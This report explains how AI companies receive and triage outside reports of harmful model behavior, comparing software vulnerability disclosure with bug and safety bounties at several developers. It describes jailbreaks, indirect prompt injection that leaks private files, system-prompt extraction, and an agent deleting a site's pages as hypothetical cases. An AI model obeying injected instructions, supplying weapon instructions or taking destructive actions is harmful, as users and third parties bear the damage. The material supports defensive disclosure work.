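# Who Inside an AI Company Receives Outside Reports of Harmful Model Behavior

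## Vulnerability reporting in software, and how reports about AI behavior differ

People outside an AI company sometimes see its models do harmful things that the company has not noticed. A user may watch a chatbot encourage someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. A researcher may find a wording that gets a model to give weapon-making instructions it should refuse to give. A website owner may discover that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) has deleted half the site's pages. Each of them needs to know whom to tell and who will read the report. Both depend on the intake route, meaning the channel through which an outside report enters a company and the team that receives it. That team may be security engineers, people who study model behavior, customer support or lawyers, and these groups work by different rules.

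Software security has the most settled rules for reporting flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). AI companies have adopted much of this system, but reports about model behavior fit it only partly. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues judged that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI is far behind that for software security.

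### How an ordinary software report travels

Suppose a researcher finds a defect in an accounting program that companies install on their own servers. The defect lets any logged-in customer read other customers' invoices by changing a number in the web address. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) would call this a vulnerability, defined as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, secrets leak, data change without permission, or the service stops working. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program is an international effort that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so people know they are discussing the same one.

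The researcher needs to know where to send the report. An older convention is to write to "security@" followed by the company's domain name, but that address may not reach anyone. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, specifies a better option, a small text file called security.txt that a company places at a fixed path on its website. The file must include a contact and an expiry date. Optional fields link to an encryption key, the company's disclosure policy or a page thanking earlier reporters.

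In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published guidance on how companies should handle vulnerability reports. An ideal report, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), contains a minimal proof of concept (just enough to show that the flaw is real), a write-up and an assessment of the impact. The guidance advises companies to respond within a set time, such as two to three business days, and to keep the reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report, undervalue it or disclose it by accident.

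The company then makes its first decision on the report, called triage: whether it is valid, how severe it is, who is responsible for it and what happens next. In the invoice case, an analyst logs in with a test account, changes the number in the address and sees a stranger's invoice, which confirms that the report is valid. To rate severity, companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. CISA also recommends a framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization for deciding which reports to deal with soonest.

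Developers then write a fix and ideally let the researcher check it before release. They should also look for similar flaws, since a program that doesn't check who may read an invoice may also lack that check for payslips. The vulnerability gets a CVE identifier, often from the supplier itself, because suppliers can join the CVE program as numbering authorities. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy (2025) describes the company as one. The company and the researcher agree on a disclosure date, and the company publishes an advisory with the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, the remedy and, with permission, the researcher's name. Customers still have to install the update, so CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists deployment as a separate phase after public awareness.

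A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is a published way to report security flaws, usually with rules of conduct but no payment. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws, and a safety bounty pays for reports of harmful or abusable model behavior, which need not be a security vulnerability. Each program publishes a scope, which lists what it accepts, rewards or refuses. Many also offer safe harbor, the company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The promise matters because probing someone else's system can fall under anti-hacking laws. Disclosure programs are no longer purely voluntary. A US directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, and CISA reads the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as requiring one from every supplier that operates in the Union.

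Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a vulnerability first and publishing later, by agreement or after a deadline. CERT/CC describes it as a loop in which someone who knows of a vulnerability keeps asking what to do about it and who else should be told, until no further action or notification is needed.

Two international standards cover the company's side of vulnerability reporting. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2018, covers disclosure, which includes how a vendor receives reports and publishes what it has learned. According to ISO's description of that standard, a companion standard covers the steps in between. The companion, ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019), gives requirements and recommendations for processing and remedying reported vulnerabilities. A revision of ISO/IEC 30111 is under way. The 2019 text applies to vendors, whereas the working draft listed by ISO applies to anyone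 involved in handling vulnerabilities, and its title now covers disclosure as well as handling.

### What the process takes for granted

The invoice report goes smoothly because it meets four assumptions. The first is that there is a discrete defect that an engineer can identify and count. The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities separately if each can be fixed independently, and it tells numbering authorities to assign a single identifier when they are unsure whether two issues can be.

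Anyone who follows the researcher's steps for reproducing a software vulnerability gets the same result. A short proof of concept can therefore settle an argument between strangers, and an analyst can validate a report in an afternoon.

The case for keeping a vulnerability secret depends on a patch being available or coming soon. OpenAI asks reporters not to publicize a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and says it will coordinate a disclosure date once a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place. If no fix is expected, the secrecy has no natural end.

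Finally, one organization is responsible for first deciding whether to assign a vulnerability an identifier. Under the CVE rules, this is the numbering authority whose declared scope fits best, often the product's supplier. Everyone else waits for its answer or follows a defined procedure to bypass it.

Ordinary software does not always meet these conditions. CERT/CC notes that repairing some internet-connected devices may mean physically replacing them, and the CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists. The difference between software and AI is therefore partly one of degree, but a report about model behavior can fail to meet three or four of the conditions at once. Which ones it fails to meet depends on the kind of report.

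### Four reports about AI

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose the researcher hides a request for nerve-agent instructions inside a stage play, and the model writes out the scene in full on three attempts in ten. A company analyst who tries the prompt twice will see two refusals about half the time, and may close the report as invalid. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports on model outputs include statistics on how often the undesirable output appears, which a report of the invoice flaw would not need.

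A jailbreak that frames a request as a stage play can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The developer can train the model against stage plays or filter its answers, and some other framing may still get through. Under one CVE rule that seems relevant, the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule does not mention jailbreaks, so applying it to a model's refusals is an inference, but company practice is consistent with that reading. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its CVE policy, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found jailbreaks among the issues that 264 AI vendors most commonly declare out of scope.

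Jailbreaks also don't fit the assumption that a flaw has a single owner, because the same jailbreak can work on several developers' models. Reporters nonetheless often write to a single vendor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, which describes a standard form, or flaw report, that anyone can send to several recipients. CERT/CC faced an extreme version of this problem with attacks that make image classifiers and similar models mislabel their inputs. The weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had no obvious party to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable systems and nobody had a list of the companies that had.

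Indirect prompt injection fits the software process much better. In this attack, instructions hidden in material a model reads make it act against its user. For example, an assistant summarizing a shared page might follow a concealed sentence and send a private file to a stranger. A close real example is a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems. An entry in the *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The injection was plausibly indirect, though the entry uses only the general term. Otherwise the flaw is recorded like any software vulnerability, with a CVE number, a named product, a range of affected versions starting at 16.0, and three releases (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2) that mark the end of the affected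 ranges.

The fit is good because the defect is in the application around the model. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* attributes this class of weakness to applications that pass trusted and untrusted instructions to the model without distinguishing between them. An engineer can change that, or limit what the assistant may do with a private file, without retraining the model. In the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group on AI similarly stressed that most issues arise in applications of models and comparatively few in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that any CVE for an attack on a model in use should be assigned to the surrounding application. That position suits companies that publish models, but the GitLab case supports it for prompt injection.

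The chatbot that endorses stopping medication is a different case. If it does so because it tends to tell users what they want to hear, a habit known as sycophancy, it has a behavioral flaw, which is a harmful pattern in how a model acts, with no single defect in code to patch. One conversation sent in by a user is weak evidence of a pattern, so the company would have to test many similar ones to find out whether it has a problem. There is no attacker, and nothing has leaked, changed or stopped working. NVIDIA places bias and other statistical behaviors of models outside the CVE definition. A fix would probably require new training or new standing instructions, and either can change the model's behavior elsewhere. Only the assumption of a single owner still holds fairly well, since one developer trained the model.

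For this reason, some researchers want a broader term. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed "flaw", defined as any unexpected model behavior outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Sycophancy can qualify under that definition, but only if the developer has stated how the model should behave. If it has not, the reporter and the company can disagree about whether the model is malfunctioning, and they cannot use the definition to settle the question.

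The software process is hardest for the owner of the damaged website, whose evidence consists of server logs and missing pages. The prompt that started the agent is in somebody else's account, so the owner cannot reproduce the event and may not even know which company's model was involved. Responsibility could lie with the person who gave the agent its task, the firm that built the agent or the developer of the underlying model. The owner wants someone to stop the agent and help restore the pages, and a patch to the model, if one is possible, comes long after that. In software security, such reports fall under incident response, whereas Foudil and Shafranovich intended security.txt for vulnerability reports. An owner who writes to the address listed there may well reach people who do not handle incidents.

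These cases help clarify a dispute that Piao and colleagues describe over whether AI vulnerabilities are special. One side says they are, because they exploit rules that a system has inferred from data, and conventional threat models leave such rules out. The other side judges by outcomes and holds that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. This second approach works well for the GitLab flaw and requires no new institutions. It does little for the user with the sycophantic chatbot, whose complaint involves no security breach. Much of the disagreement about disclosure policy therefore arises because people have different kinds of reports in mind.

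### Who reports, and who receives

Reporters differ in what they know and what they want. A user has usually found the problem by accident and has a conversation that shows it. A researcher has looked for the problem, can often supply a method and may want to publish. An evaluator tests models systematically, often under a contract with the developer. Longpre and Appel call this contracted testing second-party work, to distinguish it from in-house testing and from third-party research done without a contract. An affected third party, such as the website's owner, may have no relationship with the AI company.

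The table lists the four functions that matter on the company's side and the purpose of each. Its last two columns are inferences from those functions, and a particular company may divide the work differently.

| Receiving team | What it is for | Reports that suit it | Likely reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protecting systems, software and data; repairing vulnerabilities | Data leaks, broken access controls, prompt injection | Researchers |
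| Safety | Studying and reducing harmful model behavior | Jailbreaks, sycophancy, deception | Researchers, evaluators |
| Customer support, with trust and safety | Support solves product and account problems; trust and safety enforces usage rules and handles reports of abuse and harmful content | Harmful answers, abusive accounts | Users, affected third parties |
| Legal | Handling claims, legal duties and the terms of safe harbor | Demands for compensation; serious incidents, meaning events that a law or code obliges a developer to report to an authority | Affected third parties and their lawyers |

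The four examples do not fit neatly into these rows. The website's owner could reasonably write to any of the teams except perhaps safety, and a jailbreak that also exposes private data belongs to both security and safety. Reporters get little help choosing a team. Longpre and Appel say that uncertainty about what to report, when and to whom is a core hurdle for researchers, and that many companies offer only an email address.

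Companies publish reporting policies but rarely say which department reads what. OpenAI's policy does say that its security team investigates reports of technical vulnerabilities, but for jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses it refers people to "dedicated channels" without saying who reads the reports. Companies may be vague partly because they have trouble routing reports internally. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that as reports multiply, it can be hard to identify the right product or engineering team for a finding. O'Meara was talking about software vulnerabilities, for which reporting routes have existed for decades.

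## Security teams and bounties for software vulnerabilities

A security team at an AI company wants reports of flaws that let an attacker harm someone else, for example by reading another customer's files, acting through another customer's account or stealing the company's secrets. It will usually reject a report whose only evidence is dangerous, offensive or false model output. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all make roughly this distinction, but their rules differ slightly, and a reporter who misjudges them may get no reward.

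### A report under Anthropic's rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a public bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that hosts many companies' bug bounties. The rules it posted there in May 2026 are detailed enough to trace how a report is handled.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run a command on a user's computer without asking the user's permission. To earn a bounty, the researcher must submit reproducible steps and a working proof of concept. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, promptly check whether the vulnerability exists, and fix it as far as is feasible. Anthropic alone decides whether there is a vulnerability.

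A correct report can still go unpaid, because Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw and pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Anyone reporting the finding above in May 2026 ran this risk. Anthropic was already reworking how Claude Code asks for permission, hoping to fix the bypasses as a group, and it warned researchers that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that work would fix them.

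Anthropic also has to distinguish security flaws from intended behavior. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers any resulting damage, which could be serious, the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on. The same reasoning could frustrate a website owner whose pages an agent has deleted, because a security team might well conclude that the product had worked as configured if someone had given the agent permission to edit the site.

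Anthropic's HackerOne program covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, so jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are out of scope. Anthropic asks people to email those findings to a separate address. For example, a researcher who uses a stage play to get nerve-agent instructions out of Claude would need to email that address instead of reporting it on HackerOne.

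### How many AI vendors have a channel

Few AI vendors publish rules this detailed, and many publish none. Piao and colleagues drew their 264 companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine AI-related categories, so the sample includes model developers as well as makers of coding assistants and data-analysis platforms. For each company, the researchers looked for a security.txt file, searched the main bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site.

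The researchers found policy documents for 168 of the 264 vendors. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, not even an email address. The researchers say they may have missed a few, but that a reporter would probably have just as much trouble finding them. Some 40% of the vendors run a bug bounty and about 16% run a VDP. Another 21 offer only a contact address or something similar.

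Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mention AI issues in their policies. Model developers do much better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% have no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a chatbot open to the internet, which would make the gap less alarming.

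For the 48 policies that mention AI, the researchers then counted how often vendors declared each type of problem in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for eight of the types. Model extraction means copying a model's design or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data.

| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
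|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The 11 mentions of jailbreaking, including three acceptances, come from only a handful of companies, and most vendors in the sample don't mention the subject. Still, it is fairly clear that vendors readily accept problems they describe by what an attacker gains, such as someone else's data, but are reluctant to accept those they describe by what the model says.

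The even split on harmful or insecure output probably overstates vendors' willingness to accept reports of offensive or dangerous text. Insecure output can be an ordinary software problem, in which an application passes a model's text to another program without checking it. One company in the sample, Glean, accepts reports of "insecure output handling" and data theft.

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons vendors gave for refusing AI reports. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected behavior. Five objected that such problems can't be reproduced reliably, four said they accepted a low risk, and only two said no direct fix was possible. Vendors' policies more often depend on whether the reporter has shown that anyone was harmed than on whether anyone can patch the model, a question that gets a lot of attention in the academic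 debate about AI flaws.

### What vendors' silence means

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into three profiles. They call 46 proactive because these companies give some guidance on how to submit AI issues. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and tend to supply definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Apple, Amazon and NVIDIA, just add AI products or types of attack to an existing list. The other eight send AI issues somewhere else.

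The largest group, with 115 vendors, has a policy or a contact address but has not updated it for AI. These companies may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. In 49 cases, the vendor's program is hosted on an outside platform that has added its own menu entries for AI flaws, so a reporter can select "prompt injection" on the form without knowing whether the company accepts such reports.

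The remaining 103 vendors are classed as restrictive, a label that covers two quite different situations. Only seven of them refuse AI reports outright. Tripadvisor, for instance, declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and has excluded its AI product since 2018. The other 96 are the companies with no channel for any kind of vulnerability, and many of these may be young firms that haven't got round to setting one up. (The profiles don't quite match the rest of the study. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse make 53, more than the 48 that Piao and colleagues count as mentioning AI.)

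Piao and colleagues call the eight vendors that send AI issues elsewhere "back-channel" vendors. They include OpenAI, Dropbox, Cohere, Canva and GitHub. Their security policies mention AI issues but exclude them from rewards, and direct the reporter to an unpaid alternative, such as an online form, a reporting feature inside the product or a safety mailbox. Some policies give no direction except to tell the "AI developer team".

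A separate address shows that the company wants to keep these reports out of the queue for security bugs. It does not show that a different team reads them, since at a small company the same person could check both mailboxes. Piao and colleagues recommend that future work find out which department receives the submissions. They suggest, as "a provocative simplification", that software engineers get the traditional bug reports and data scientists get the AI ones, but they neither have nor claim to have evidence for this. Their study covers published policies, so it could not have determined who receives the reports.

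Policies also change quickly. At least 20 companies in the sample made AI-related changes to their policies in 2024, and more than 15 did so in 2025 up to August, when the data end. Several of the largest developers have since changed their rules again or added programs. Anthropic's place among the nine keenest vendors depends on counting more than one of its programs. Its HackerOne rules of May 2026 alone would make it a back-channel vendor, since they exclude model behavior and offer a mailbox instead, but it also pays selected researchers for jailbreaks under a different program.

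### Google

Until October 2025, Google took reports about its AI products through a program for abuse risks. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A technique for raising a business's Google Maps rating with many fake reviews would qualify, but a complaint that one business seems to have fake reviews would not.

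Google tells reporters in these rules that security engineers triage their reports, a detail that companies rarely document. The reward depended on the attack's estimated harm and its likelihood of working. A probable, high-impact attack could earn $13,337, while an improbable one with little impact earned only a credit on Google's public list of contributors.

For AI products, the program accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account. It excluded jailbreaks in which people produced forbidden or false content in their own session. It also excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, including answering harmful questions whose answers were available online. Google (2023) had set that condition in its first criteria for AI bugs.

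Reporters evidently found the boundary unclear. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that two Google security managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, acknowledged that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". In response, Google created a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which its security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced on October 6 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The new program combined the rules for AI security and AI abuse into one set and moved AI reports out of the abuse program.

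Google's new AI bug bounty covers problems in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary login bug on the Gemini website would presumably go through Google's normal bounty. The top category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. Other categories include leaking sensitive information, copying a confidential model's parameters, and planting something that keeps manipulating a victim's AI tools.

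The amount also depends on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a maximum of $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps, and $15,000 for a similar attack on a standard product such as AI Studio. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the total to $30,000.

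Press accounts disagree about whether Google pays for reports of prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine list it as excluded, along with jailbreaks and problems of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), while TechRadar lists it as eligible. The most likely explanation is that payment depends on what an attack does rather than on the technique. If hidden text makes Gemini write something silly, the reporter would get nothing, but if it makes Gemini send a private file to a stranger, the report would qualify as a leak of sensitive data.

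### OpenAI

OpenAI opened its bug bounty program in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. Fortune (2023) reported that in the first days it took two hours on average to confirm or reject a submission, and that the 14 flaws identified by then had earned an average of $1,287.50. The maximum reward was $20,000 at the time. According to DIGIT, it has since risen to $100,000.

Two hours is plausible for a leaked password or a broken permission check, but not for a report that a model tends to flatter people. From the start, OpenAI excluded the content of model prompts and responses unless the reporter could show an "additional directly verifiable security impact", according to the program's page, as quoted by TechTarget. OpenAI said this was because model safety issues are not individual, discrete bugs.

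A chatbot's abusive message is out of scope, but a reply containing another customer's data is presumably in scope under that exception for security impact, because it is proof of a leak. OpenAI has also run a separate safety bounty since March 2026, but asks people who find a way past access permissions to use the security program instead.

A valid security report may not lead to an entry in the CVE list, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers mainly for flaws in software it distributes, and generally not for flaws on its own servers, which it can fix without anyone installing an update. Since people use ChatGPT largely through those servers, the number of CVEs OpenAI assigns would be a poor measure of how many reports its security team has received or acted on.

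### Microsoft

Microsoft is the only one of the four companies whose security team investigates some reports about content. Outside reports go to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which first described how it rates AI flaws in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current classification covers both vulnerabilities and harmful content.

Microsoft rates the severity of a vulnerability by its consequences. Prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something first, the rating drops to important. When an attacker extracts information from the model itself, the rating depends on how confidential that information is. Copying a confidential model is critical, but working out whether a particular record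 was in its training data is moderate at most, and counts only if the attacker can be reasonably sure of the answer.

Researchers often get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. Microsoft does not consider this a vulnerability, even though it can look impressive. Under its older rules, Google accepted the finding only if the extracted text contained sensitive information.

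Microsoft classifies each report of a content issue as in or out of scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating. Its categories include self-harm, hate speech, unfair treatment, election misinformation and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It considers the depth of the model's answer, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. The weapons category covers only information that is not readily available to the public, so a report that the model gave encyclopedia facts when asked for a stage play would be out of scope, though it might be in scope if the play contained a working synthesis route.

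Microsoft's security center cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material and sends people to the reporting features in Microsoft products or to a separate form. For everything else on the list, it "actively welcome[s]" submissions about safety and societal harm and uses them to revise its own standards. A person on the security side may therefore read the report, but this is not a promise to fix the problem.

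### Programs under strain

In 2026, bounty programs also had to handle many more reports, because AI tools made them easy to produce. Google changed its bounties that spring partly for this reason, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). The new terms steer researchers toward complex flaws that still require human expertise. Google still expected to pay more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it had paid across its programs in 2025. The Internet Bug Bounty, which has rewarded people for finding flaws in widely used software, stopped taking submissions for a time.

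Other companies have asked reporters for more proof. GitHub tells newcomers to build a working proof of concept before submitting, and says that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". In May, Microsoft (2026) instead kept its existing threshold for deciding which flaws require a fix, and warned customers to expect urgent updates more often.

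These pressures also apply to harmful content. Anyone with a chatbot account can get a harmful answer in a few minutes, and an AI tool can produce thousands. A program that paid for each one would have to read them all.

### Whether bounties suit harmful content

Google has given the fullest argument for keeping content problems out of bounties, which is that the company learns about them from trends across many reports, while a bounty quickly rewards one person for one finding. SecurityWeek reports that Google does not believe its reward program is "the right format" for such problems, because the program is meant to encourage security and abuse reports with timely and valuable rewards. Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report content problems through the feedback function in each product, which records the model version and the user's context. Google's AI safety teams need those details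 to diagnose the behavior and then carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

This argument is persuasive for many content problems. Paying for one conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking medicine wouldn't help anyone find out how often the model does this. A thousand feedback reports, each with the model version attached, might show that the behavior began with a particular update. The usual bounty rules would also be hard to apply. Two people might get the same dangerous answer, one by framing the request as a stage play and the other as a film script. A company that pays only the first person to report a flaw would have to decide whether they had found one flaw or two, which is not obvious.

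The argument is weaker for a jailbreak that works repeatedly and gives access to dangerous information. Google's abuse program suggests that such findings could be rewarded. Google noted in the program's rules that abuse risks are often inherent to product features and so may have no simple fix, but it still paid for reports of them by rewarding techniques rather than individual cases, as with the fake reviews on Google Maps. A jailbreak program could likewise pay for a general method of getting around a model's refusals but not for a single bad answer.

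According to Piao and colleagues, Google has also excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense when someone gets a chatbot to swear. It makes much less sense when someone gets nerve-agent instructions, because the people at risk are not using the chatbot.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection. It argues that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak, so companies should pay for dangerous findings even when they are hard to reproduce. That is a good reason to take rare failures seriously, but it doesn't show that bounties are an effective way to find them, and the post has no data on that. The post also suggests that companies conduct internal studies, since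 the programs may make a negligible difference.

The post also recommends that companies eventually pay for reports of hallucinations, once they are rare enough that internal testing no longer finds new ones. For now, Google has the stronger argument. False statements vary widely in importance, and someone would have to check each one. Dangerous technical information is a much narrower class, and the test of whether the information is available elsewhere, already in Google's older rules and Microsoft's current ones, would narrow it further.

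A company could ask for the model version and a copy of the conversation on a bounty form, just as Anthropic asks for steps that its staff can reproduce. Google's point about metadata is therefore not really about payment. A feedback button is attached to a single answer, so it may not suit a researcher who has found a method that works on dozens of questions.

Google's reasoning is about who should be paid for reports. A company could accept all of it and still let its security team receive reports about dangerous content and pass them on. Microsoft's arrangement is close to this, since its security center investigates some content issues without rating their severity.

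On June 30, 2026, however, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, modeled on the CVSS scores that security teams use for software flaws. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. If the companies can agree on one, a security team could rate a jailbreak report much as it rates a data leak, which would greatly weaken one practical objection to accepting such reports. The scale would do little for a user whose chatbot gave bad medical advice, because nobody in that conversation was trying to get around a safeguard.

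## Safety teams and bounties for model behavior

A researcher whose jailbreak falls outside a security program's scope has few other places to report it. OpenAI's public safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run paid programs that invite selected researchers to attack particular safeguards, and Anthropic has a mailbox for other reports about how its models behave, but doesn't pay for them.

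### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The program runs on Bugcrowd and follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with some additions. A report can earn up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that much, a researcher must show a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend clear steps for dealing with it. Even then, OpenAI decides the amount.

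Much of the scope concerns agents, including OpenAI's Atlas browser, its programming tool Codex and the connectors that let ChatGPT read data from other services. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent into doing something harmful or leaking the victim's information. A typical case would be an assistant that obeys a hidden sentence and leaks a private file.

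The hijack must work at least 50% of the time. This presumably saves the triage staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some attacks that would be useful to an attacker. A concealed sentence that works on 30% of attempts would not qualify, but if 1,000 people asked their assistants to summarize a page containing it, the attacker could expect to hijack about 300 of those assistants.

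OpenAI's announcement also doesn't set a number of attempts, which matters for attacks near the 50% threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of working at least five times in ten tries, which would make it appear to qualify. Over 100 tries, its chance of working at least half the time falls to about 3%. A reporter and an analyst who each run ten tests could easily disagree about the same attack.

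OpenAI has two more agent categories. One covers an agent that performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The other covers any other potentially harmful action by an agent, provided the report indicates plausible and material harm. The owner of the website with the deleted pages might qualify under the second category if the agent was an OpenAI product. The owner could easily show the harm but would struggle to identify the product or reproduce the event.

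Researchers can also report leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals such information about reasoning (presumably the working that a model writes before it answers). These leaks mainly hurt OpenAI. Account integrity is more closely connected to public safety, because banning someone who keeps asking for weapon instructions achieves little if that person can easily get back in. OpenAI accepts reports of ways to get around its controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evade a suspension or ban.

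OpenAI's public program excludes jailbreaks, with no exception for those that have a serious impact. Its examples are mild ones, in which a model uses rude language or gives information that anyone could find with a search engine. A separate exclusion covers "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which could suggest that a serious jailbreak would qualify, but OpenAI refers researchers interested in jailbreaks to private campaigns on particular harms. The researcher who obtained nerve-agent instructions with a stage play would therefore probably get nothing from the public program.

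OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions to reward reports of flaws outside the listed categories if the flaws open a direct path to user harm and the researcher identifies "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The chatbot that encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine plausibly meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because the remedy for sycophancy is usually more training. A researcher who could trace the behavior to one line in the model's standing instructions would have a much better case, but outsiders can seldom do that. The exception therefore assumes, as ordinary vulnerability reporting does, that somebody can patch the flaw.

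OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both triage submissions and may move a report from one program to the other "depending on scope and ownership". This helps reporters who choose the wrong form, as many probably will, since a prompt injection that leaks data could reasonably go to either program.

The choice of program can also affect the reward. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its security bounties in November. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, while the maximum for an exceptional one remains $100,000 before bonuses. If OpenAI pays by the rules of the program where a report ends up, moving the report could change its maximum reward more than tenfold.

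OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the safety bounty team works with the people who train and study its models. A report may reach a safety team but not anyone who can change a model's behavior.

### Paying for universal jailbreaks

Both companies have offered much more for a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. Anthropic says it cares about breadth because, when an attack takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. Getting help with only one step of making a weapon is of limited use.

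The table lists the main programs the two companies have announced.

| Opened | Company | Target | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | Universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
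| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Five questions on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later models | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | None announced |

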